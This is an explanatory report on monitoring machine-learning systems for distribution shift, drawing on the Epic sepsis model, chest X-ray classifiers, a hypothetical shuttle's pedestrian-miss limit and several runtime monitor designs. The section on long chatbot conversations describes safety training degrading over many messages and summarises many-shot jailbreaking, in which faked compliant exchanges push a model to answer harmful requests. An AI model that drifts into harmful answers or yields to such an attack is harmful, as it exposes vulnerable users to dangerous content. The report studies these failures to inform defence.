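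Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, makes a widely used model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, then offered it to hospitals across the United States. The declared domain in effect included any hospital that used Epic's records and had adult inpatients.

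In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

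Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it said customers should do before using it. Epic thereby conceded that accuracy depends on the site, but its objection doesn't explain why. Michigan's patients and its habits of ordering tests may have differed from those in the training data. The study also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which changes which predictions count as correct. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is therefore a poor measure of distribution shift alone, though it does show how far a buyer could be misled.

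The Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed its patient population and the model was raising spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). Another 2021 study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Part of that increase may have been justified, since the remaining patients were sicker, but a count of alerts cannot distinguish justified alerts from spurious ones.

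A study of chest X-rays came closer to isolating a cause. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to recognise which institution an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

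To test this suspicion, they made pneumonia ten times as common in the training images from one institution as in those from the other. The resulting network did better on new images from those two institutions than a network trained on balanced data, but it did no better on images from Indiana. The link between institution and pneumonia was a spurious correlation like the one in the shuttle's zebra crossings, except that the researchers created it on purpose. The network was a research model, so no patient's treatment depended on it.

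Drift does not always do such damage. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data*, tracked a chest X-ray classifier at a Canadian hospital network as COVID-19 arrived. The images changed because many more patients had a disease absent from the model's training data, but the model's accuracy on the findings it was built to recognise stayed roughly level. A team monitoring only accuracy would have missed the drift, but stopping the model at the first sign of it would have withdrawn a tool that still worked.

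The study compared three ways of detecting drift and found that their sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient characteristics had changed. It also used artificial shifts, whose size the researchers could control. Its reassuring result applies to one classifier and one set of findings. If the hospital had wanted the model to recognise COVID-19 itself, the same images would have been a serious problem.

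Later work has tried to identify the shifts that do matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts death in hospital, using the records of 143,049 adult inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals. The study found harmful shifts linked to the type of hospital, how patients arrived and changes in laboratory tests. Updating the model when a drift detector signalled a shift improved its performance during the pandemic. Unlike the X-ray classifier, this model relied on measurements that the pandemic and differences between hospitals directly altered, which may be why it was more vulnerable.

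### Chatbots: long conversations

A chatbot's conditions of use prohibit some uses, such as seeking help with a crime, but they don't usually limit how long someone may talk to it. A conversation of hundreds of messages is therefore permitted use, even if most conversations are far shorter.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI published the statement on the day that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it over his long exchanges with ChatGPT. The company later denied in court that ChatGPT had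 caused his death, and said that the chatbot had urged him many times to seek help.

OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate models that look for dangerous content and can block a reply. In the same statement, the company said it was adjusting the classifiers' thresholds after some content had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

An explanation based on distribution shift is easy to construct. If most of the examples in safety training are short, a long conversation is an under-represented case inside the declared domain. OpenAI has not published the lengths of its training conversations, so outsiders cannot check this. There is also a duller explanation for some of the failures. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply once in every 1,000 sensitive messages, regardless of where the message comes in the conversation. The chance of at least one unsafe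 reply in 200 such messages is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Long conversations would then contain more failures even though the safeguards had not weakened. To demonstrate weakening, a tester has to show that the failure rate *per reply* rises as the conversation gets longer.

Experiments on older models do show an effect of that sort. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave chatbots a persona and found that they drifted from it significantly within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers traced this partly to the model's attention mechanism, which gave less weight to the original instructions as the conversation grew. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled the model's input with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more exchanges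 they added, the more often the model complied with a new harmful request. This was a deliberate attack, however, and the text they used is very different from what an unhappy user would write while talking to a chatbot all night.

OpenAI reported its own measurements in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On a difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, which it selected because they were likely to go wrong. By then the company had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models and had introduced parental controls.

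The company has since replaced GPT-5, so these percentages are weak evidence about its current models. They also cannot be read as a risk like the shuttle's 0.5%, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases instead of sampling ordinary use.

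## Turning a safety requirement into a measurable limit

This report has not yet shown how the hazard analysis produced the shuttle's 0.5% limit. An alarm set at 0.5% is only as good as the reasoning behind that number, so an assessor will want to see every step from the harm to the limit.

### From a collision to a miss rate

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a University of York method for building safety cases, extends the usual process of turning system requirements into component requirements by adding requirements for the model. Engineers first state, without machine learning terms, what the component must do. In the guide's example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. The engineers then write requirements for the model's output, such as detecting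 people with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

The shuttle's makers could follow the same route. All the numbers are again invented.

| Step | For the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle fails to brake and hits a pedestrian in its path |
| System requirement | At most 0.01 such collisions a month across the fleet, or about one in eight years |
| Component requirement | The camera detects pedestrians within 30 metres early enough for the shuttle to stop |
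| Quantity observed in service | The share of those pedestrians whom the camera does not detect in time |
| Limit | 0.5% |

The last line follows from the second. The fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a month within 30 metres. Suppose that 1 in 500 of them is on a course that ends in a collision unless the shuttle brakes, and that a separate short-range radar stops the shuttle for 9 in 10 of the people the camera misses. If the camera's miss rate is *m*, the expected number of collisions a month is

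10,000 × 1/500 × *m* × 1/10 = 2*m*

To keep 2*m* at or below 0.01, *m* must be at most 0.005, or 0.5%. Without the radar the limit would be 0.05%. AMLAS tells engineers to take such redundancy into account, because it reduces how much they have to prove about the model.

The calculation assumes that the camera is as likely to miss someone on a collision course as anyone else. If it is worse at detecting people who step out between parked cars, a limit of 0.5% is too lenient. The fleet meets only 20 people a month on a collision course, too few to measure a miss rate of 0.5%, so the makers count misses among everyone the fleet meets and have to defend the assumption.

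A camera that reported a person in every image would meet any limit on misses, so its makers also need a limit on false detections. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues set both in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built and tested in a driving simulator. They judged missing a pedestrian to be the more severe hazard, but one where the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard for no reason. Their limits allow the camera to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and to make false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1% of images.

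SMIRK's accuracy requirement of 93% comes from the AMLAS example, which only illustrated what a requirement might look like. Borg and colleagues checked the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. An engineer who borrows a threshold needs to check it in a similar way, because it was not derived from the new vehicle's braking performance.

The derivation is easier for simpler sensors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. On a road, a laser alone cannot tell pedestrians from vehicles, so a car using this rule would stop for every obstacle and hardly move. Raw camera pixels do not measure anything in the requirement, so the monitor has to check the model itself.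 The paper suggests using the hazard analysis to find the situations in which a model's error is dangerous, since an error that matters at one speed and distance may be harmless at another.

### Misses per image and misses per encounter

Developers usually test detectors image by image, but the shuttle's limit applies to encounters with people. Converting a miss rate per image into a miss rate per encounter requires knowing how the misses cluster. Suppose the camera takes ten images of each pedestrian while there is still time to stop, and the shuttle brakes if the detector finds the person in any of them.

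| How the misses fall | Images missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% of people missed in every image, the others at random | 10% | 1% |
| 10% of people missed in every image, the others in none | 10% | 10% |

The same per-image rate can be far inside the 0.5% limit or twenty times over it. The middle row is probably closest to a real street, where someone whose coat blends into the background will blend in for several images in a row.

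A per-image rate also gives more weight to people who stay in view longer. If 99 people waiting at a stop appear in 200 images each, and one person running into the road appears in ten, a camera that misses only the runner has a per-image miss rate of 0.05% but has missed 1% of the people.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out the conversion for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and detects it with a laser scanner. Their calculations and simulations showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds causes a crash. At ten images a second, that is five images. The car's tracking software remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times running, so a crash takes at least 14 missed images out of at most 55 during the approach. If the misses are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of 14 or more is

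Σ (from *l* = 14 to 55) C(55, *l*) · *p*ˡ · (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ˡ

where C(55, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* images out of 55. A *p* of 6.7% gives about 1 in 87,000 approaches, and a *p* of 11% gives about 1 in 485. The per-image rate rises by less than two thirds while the danger rises almost 180-fold. Salay and colleagues point out that independence fails for unusual-looking vehicles, because a detector that misses one once will probably go on missing it.

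Kaakai and Raffi's *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (2023) also prioritizes persistent errors. In their industrial experience, a single wrong output does not lead directly to an accident, because designers remove single points of failure. An assessor should check that the designers did this.

SMIRK also has a requirement for short runs of images. In 99% of sequences of five images, the camera may miss a pedestrian at most once. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the paper's results use a limit of 3%. The complete system failed in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

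### Conditions that must hold at every moment

A limit on a rate allows the camera to miss someone sometimes, but other requirements allow no exceptions. Suppose the shuttle must never come within 0.3 metres of a person. Engineers can express this in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give the definitions. The "always" operator, written □ with a time interval, holds at time *t* if the condition after it is true at every moment of that interval, counted from *t*. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres, the requirement for the next two seconds is

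□[0,2] (*d* > 0.3)

This is either true or false. The robustness value ρ adds how narrowly the system satisfied or violated the condition. For a single moment it is the margin, *d* − 0.3. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the interval:

ρ = min (*d*(*t*′) − 0.3), for *t*′ from *t* to *t* + 2

A positive value means that the system met the condition, and a negative value means that it did not. Here the shuttle passes two people and measures the distance every half second:

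| | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: distance (m) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| Margin (m) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.1** |
| Second person: distance (m) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Margin (m) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | **−0.1** |

A single bad moment determines the result, however large the margin was the rest of the time. The result also depends on how the distances are measured. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 0.7 metres between two of these readings and could come too close without it being recorded. If the camera supplies the distances and misses the person, the margin will look ample. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the monitor has every obstacle's exact position. On a real shuttle, the distances should come from a sensor that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses.

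Their first example is a cart that balances a pole. For 20 time steps, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The researchers changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the motion differed greatly from the motion in training, yet the robustness value stayed high. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have raised alarms even though the cart was in no danger of breaking the limits.

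The example has a flaw that is easy to copy. Its robustness value is the smaller of a margin in degrees and a margin in units of distance. The distance margin never exceeds 2.4, so the pole's angle cannot affect the result until it passes 9.6 degrees. Engineers should put margins on a common scale before combining them.

An "always" condition can also apply to the inputs. Kaakai and Raffi monitored a model that inspects welds at a Renault plant and required every image to stay within set ranges of brightness and blur. They found the brightness range by altering test images until the model's accuracy dropped sharply. In an independent test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90 to 100% of the degraded images, depending on the type of fault, but 21 to 32% of its alarms were false. Even when an alarm is correct, the model may still have judged the weld correctly, because the alarm shows only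 that the image was poor.

The robustness value shrinks before it reaches zero, so a monitor may also be able to predict the value and warn in advance. Engineers can combine the two forms of requirement, for example by limiting the share of trips on which the value falls below zero.

### Limits for each group and condition

An average can hide a group with a much higher failure rate, as it did with the shuttle's two depots. In simulated daylight, SMIRK's camera model missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%, against a limit of 7%. But in the 1,031 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture, the miss rate was 16%. Pedestrians at the edge are entering or leaving the camera's view, and some are stepping into the road.

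SMIRK also contains an unfamiliar-input monitor, which prevents needless braking by rejecting detections that do not resemble the training data. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 images to 23. But it also rejected real people, which raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. Across all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 among about 67,600 images of men, but only from 74 to 87 among about as many images of women. The simulator had only a few human figures, so one character's clothes may explain the gap. The system still met its 7% limit, even though it missed men about 30 times as often as women, mostly because of a safety component.

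The strictest remedy is to apply the shuttle's 0.5% limit separately to clear days, rain and low sun, so that the mix of conditions no longer matters. The current camera would not meet the limit in low sun.

Engineers can instead divide the overall limit like a budget, as Salay and colleagues do with the risk of a crash. Limits of 0.2% on clear days, 0.4% in rain and 1.8% in low sun would just fit the winter mix:

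0.60 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.15 × 1.8% = 0.49%

This works only while no more than about 15% of pedestrians are encountered in low sun, so the operator must monitor that share too. It also lets the camera miss people in low sun nine times as often as on clear days. The operator, the regulator and the public have to judge whether that is acceptable, because it can't be calculated.

Each limit needs its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is at most 0.5%, the makers need about 600 encounters without a miss, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 5%. If there are any misses, they need more encounters. Since 5% of pedestrians appear in low sun, ordinary driving would have to supply 12,000 encounters to include 600 in low sun. For a group that makes up 0.1% of pedestrians, the total is 600,000, or five years of the fleet's service.

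Salay and colleagues ran into this problem. Their detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary images and 4.5% of crowded ones. But they had 1,479 ordinary images and only 67 crowded ones, so the upper confidence bounds were 6.7% for ordinary images and 11% for crowded ones. Crowded scenes, at most 4.3% of the total, then accounted for 89% of the calculated risk. The 11% bound was high mainly because there were so few crowded images. With 1,479 of them and the same miss rate, it would have been 5.9%.

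The makers therefore have to choose their groups. Good candidates are those where the hazard analysis or known camera weaknesses give reason to expect more misses. Targeted recording, such as driving towards the sun on winter afternoons, costs far less than waiting for enough cases to turn up.

### Treating a breached limit as evidence

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, links each such limit to a claim in the safety case. It calls the measurement and its threshold a safety performance indicator (SPI). If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Missing an ordinary performance target, by contrast, does not necessarily cast doubt on the product's safety.

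The shuttle's miss rate is an obvious SPI, but the figures used to derive its limit can be SPIs too. They come from two claims in the safety case, that 1 pedestrian in 500 is on a collision course and that the radar catches 9 in 10 of the people the camera misses. If service records show that the radar catches only 8 in 10, the permitted miss rate falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. The camera's measured miss rate of 0.29% is then too high even though the camera has not changed, and a team that monitored only the camera would not notice.

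Hodge and colleagues take the same view of violations in service and call for the system to log them, because they would invalidate the safety case. The developer can then repair the system, restrict its use, or revise the claim and show that the system is still safe enough. Raising the threshold until the alarm stops revises the claim without showing that the system is still safe enough.

### What practitioners find difficult

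Few teams work this neatly. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, draws on ten interviews with people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for vehicles. It identifies 17 challenges.

A declared domain does not specify what share of the data each condition should make up. Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another had a requirement to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant.

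Five had trouble defining metrics for monitors, and some did not know how a model's confidence score related to whether it was correct. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier wanted to keep the details secret. Five found little help in their companies' safety standards. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but none for software.

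Monitors also use computing power that the rest of the system needs, and they can reject correct detections, as SMIRK's did. One interviewee objected that teams were shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which would also allow monitors that need less computing power.

*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind the study, reports that interviewees disagreed about what a monitor is for. Some wanted to check assumptions about sensor noise, and others wanted to collect unusual cases for training. The thesis also describes a time limit, which a miss rate does not include. Car engineers set a maximum time for dealing with a fault and divide it between detecting the fault and reacting to it, so even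 a correct alarm is useless if it comes after that time.

Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the companies' contacts helped choose whom the researchers met. The interviews also took place before the car industry had a published specification for AI safety.

### What standards and law ask for in service

ISO published that specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It covers AI in road vehicles and includes post-release measures such as monitoring in the field. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before its members agree on a full international standard. Like the other regimes below, it leaves developers to work out an error limit for their own system.

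EASA's concept paper on AI in aviation calls for monitoring both the declared domain and performance, but it is guidance rather than law. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan, and organisations that use such a system must monitor its operation. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so providers should check the dates in the current text. The duties do not apply directly to road vehicles or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own sectors' laws.

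The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recommended in draft guidance in January 2025 that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance after release. The recommendation is not binding, although separate rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift.

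## Choosing what the monitor watches

A shuttle on the street cannot count the pedestrians its camera misses, because it has no correct record on board of which pedestrians were there. So its monitor has to watch a quantity it can measure, and the shuttle's makers have to show that this quantity rises and falls with the miss rate.

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they check. A declared-domain monitor checks the operating conditions, an unfamiliar-input monitor compares the input with the training data, and a model-error monitor checks the model's internal values or output. This is stricter than common usage, since researchers have published many methods that check a network's internal values under the name "out-of-distribution detection", and Dario and colleagues class these as model-error monitors. An odd internal value can come from an odd image or from a network processing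 an ordinary image incorrectly, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Rules on the declared conditions

A declared-domain monitor can be as simple as a list of ranges. For the runway detector, it takes the aircraft's distance from the runway, two angles that describe its approach path, and its roll, pitch and yaw. It rejects the image if any of these six values is outside its permitted range. Engineers can verify such rules one by one, which helps with certification. But every rule needs a sensor or a record to supply the data it checks. The runway declaration also requires clear daylight, which the monitor cannot check because the data set has no weather information.

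*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports a flight test of a declared-domain monitor at the German Aerospace Center. An air taxi must not land if anyone is standing on the landing pad, so a network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people. In the test, a six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people. The declared domain was a height of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, a speed of up to 10 metres a second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside set boundaries on an airfield. Even the height had to be calculated, because satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth. The monitor subtracted the elevation of the terrain, which it took from a map.

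The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. Some flights broke the limits on purpose, at heights of 10 and 80 metres, at 15 metres a second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the declared domain |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |
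| Mannequins detected (recall) | 51% | 87% |

The limits evidently excluded conditions in which the detector did badly. The size of the improvement is less informative, because it depends on how many flights broke the limits and by how much. An operator who rarely left the domain would gain little. Inside the domain, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the rules could not flag those misses. The test also did not include a fallback, because the monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot.

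For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within the limits. No declared condition describes the tape, just as none describes the shuttle's new lens coating, so a monitor has to examine the image to detect it.

A monitor that only checks rules would also give no warning during the shuttle's winter, while the risk rises from 0.29% to 0.61%. Its sensors would be more useful if the monitor also recorded how often each condition occurred.

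### How unlike the training data an image is

Torens and colleagues detected the tape with an unfamiliar-input monitor that reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness** is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours.
- **Entropy** measures how varied the grey values are, and stands in for contrast. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*, it is −Σ *p*(*i*) · log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8.
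- **Edges** is the share of pixels where a filter finds an abrupt change in brightness.

The monitor computes these four numbers for every training image, fits a curve to each number's distribution, and marks the extreme ranges, where there were few examples. In service, it can flag an image if any of the four falls in an extreme range. On the taped flight the edge value never exceeded 0.01, while on the other flights it never fell below 0.1. The other three numbers hardly differed between the flights, so the monitor would have missed the blur if its designers had left out the edge value.

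Four separate checks add up. If each excludes 1% of ordinary images, together they exclude between 1 and 4%, depending on the overlap. They also ignore combinations. Suppose that in the shuttle's recordings bright images usually contain many edges, with a correlation *r* of 0.9. Low sun can produce an image that is bright but washed out, with few edges. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two properties that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages, it is

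*d* = √[(*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)]

An image two standard deviations above average in both brightness and edges has a distance of 2.1, while one two above in brightness and two below in edges has a distance of 8.9. Separate limits of 2.3 standard deviations on brightness and edges would pass both images, but a limit on the distance could reject only the second. Torens and colleagues use this distance to combine their four properties. They note that a stricter limit should make the remaining detections more accurate but leaves the system without a detection more often.

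Four numbers describe an image's appearance but almost none of its content. An image of a wheelchair user in good light may have ordinary brightness and edges. Other monitors therefore use a neural network to turn the image into a long list of numbers, called features. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) take the features from large general-purpose vision models. They fit a probability distribution to the features of the training images and score each new image by how probable its features are. The method doesn't need access to the driving model, so it would suit a team whose supplier keeps the model secret.

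One study used a monitor to rate how familiar street images were to networks that label each part of a scene. The networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, and were tested on scenes from India. For one network, the standard score for overlap with the correct labels was 43.6 out of 100 on all the Indian images and 49.4 on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. Familiarity therefore gives some information about errors, but gaining about six points meant discarding three-quarters of the images. Small shifts were also hard to detect. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the best combination of methods still accepted 36% of images with thin artificial fog, though none with thicker fog.

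Distance in feature space can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if their features differ from those of familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. On other image collections, using only the most informative features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the features that helped most with one collection made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know which shift is coming therefore cannot choose the right features in advance.

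### Signs that the model has erred

Dario and colleagues use a box monitor to look for errors. The method comes from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) and works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep the correct detections.
2. For each one, record the values in a chosen layer, here the last one before the output.
3. Sort these lists of values into clusters of similar ones.
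4. For each cluster, note the smallest and largest value in every position. These limits form a box.
5. In service, accept a detection if its values fit inside one of the boxes, and reject it otherwise.

Suppose the layer has only two values, and one cluster of correct pedestrian detections ranges from 2.1 to 4.0 in the first and from −1.5 to 0.3 in the second. A new detection with values 3.2 and −0.4 falls inside the box formed by these ranges. One with 3.2 and 1.1 falls outside, so the monitor rejects it unless another box contains it. The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per value.

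Restricting the first step to correct detections keeps the boxes tighter, because misclassified training images tend to lie far from the others of their class and would stretch them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), one of the image classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%. The share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

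Confidence monitors, which are simpler still, reject a prediction if the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty, because a model can have low confidence about which familiar class an image belongs to and high confidence about an image that belongs to none. The objection is serious if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. It matters less for detecting errors, since a model that gives two familiar classes similar probabilities has a fair chance of picking the wrong one. In both uses, the monitor misses wrong predictions made with high confidence.

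A monitor can also compare outputs over time. If the shuttle's detector finds a pedestrian in three images, loses them in the next two and then finds them again, something has probably gone wrong, because people don't disappear and reappear. Other checks reject detections with an impossible size or position. Such checks require knowledge of the application, and Dario and colleagues describe them as highly specific to it.

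All these methods have a weakness that matters for the shuttle, whose requirement limits missed pedestrians. If the detector misses someone in every image, it produces no detection, so the monitor has no values to fit into a box, no confidence score and no flicker to examine. A monitor that examines only detections is better suited to finding false ones. Dario and colleagues cite another team's monitor designed to catch missed traffic signs, so some monitors may be able to catch misses, but a buyer should ask whether a monitor was tested on missed objects or false detections.

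### Are unfamiliar inputs a good guide to errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's task is to reject wrong predictions, and that researchers came to use the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a substitute. A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, so a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs will reject some correct predictions and accept some wrong ones.

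To find out how much this matters, they took three standard collections of small images and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets had new kinds of object, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had images altered to make the network err. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave the 54 scenarios. They already knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect unfamiliar-input monitor and count the errors it would let through.

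Even the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of errors in most scenarios involving new kinds of object, the most favourable case. It did worse on the altered images, where it also rejected many correct predictions. Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that those best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors. The box monitor, for example, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its published score on unfamiliar images could therefore pick one that is worse at detecting errors.

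The exact percentages do not apply to a street, because they come from small images and depend on how many unfamiliar images the researchers mixed into each test. With fewer unfamiliar images, a larger share of the errors would have fallen on familiar ones, and the perfect monitor would have missed more of them. The shuttle's winter is the extreme case, because low sun becomes three times as common but each image taken in low sun is as familiar as before. A perfect monitor that checks images one at a time would accept all of these images and miss every additional error.

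Lin and colleagues show the opposite failure, false alarms, with their cart and pole. For each combination of gravity, pole length and pole mass, they ran 100 simulations and estimated how probable the motion would have been under the training conditions. The probability dropped sharply at many settings where the pole stayed up.

On average, the network that pushes the cart coped with changes in the pole's mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and within a certain range of pole lengths. An alarm based on improbable motion could not have distinguished the unfamiliar settings that hurt performance from those that didn't.

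The robustness value, the smallest margin to the limits, indicated success much better, as expected, since Lin and colleagues calculated it from the same limits that defined success. It also requires true positions, so the shuttle's makers could not use it as is.

The York review argues for monitoring unfamiliar inputs, even though Hodge and colleagues accept that a system may handle them safely and criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They argue that a safety case rests on tests under assumed conditions, so nobody can guarantee what the system will do with an input unlike anything in those tests. An operator who waits for proof of error may not get it until there is an accident. They also want monitors to look at groups of inputs as well as single ones, to find slow changes and to prompt retraining and a review of the safety case.

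The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Guérin and colleagues have labelled test data in which they can check whether a monitor finds errors, while Hodge and colleagues are concerned with conditions for which no such data exist. For a shift inside the declared domain, where the makers have test results for each condition, it is better to judge a monitor by whether it finds errors. Watching for unfamiliar inputs makes more sense for a failing sensor, which can produce images that nobody thought to test.

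### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues ran one monitor from each family on the same task. They measured the results with a method from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. It assigns two scores to what happens after each input, one for safety and one for progress with the system's task, and defines three measures:

- **Safety gain** is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
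- **Residual hazard** is the average safety score that a model without errors would achieve, minus the average with the real model and its monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the average task score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. The safety gain can be negative if the fallback is dangerous, for example if the shuttle stops on a tram line. All three are averages over the cases in the declared domain, weighted by how often each case occurs. Like the miss rate, they depend on the mix of conditions, so a monitor that scores well in summer may score badly in winter.

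For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues simplified the scores. The detector gets an image wrong if it misses the runway or reports a false one. Safety gain is the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the detector gets right but the monitor rejects.

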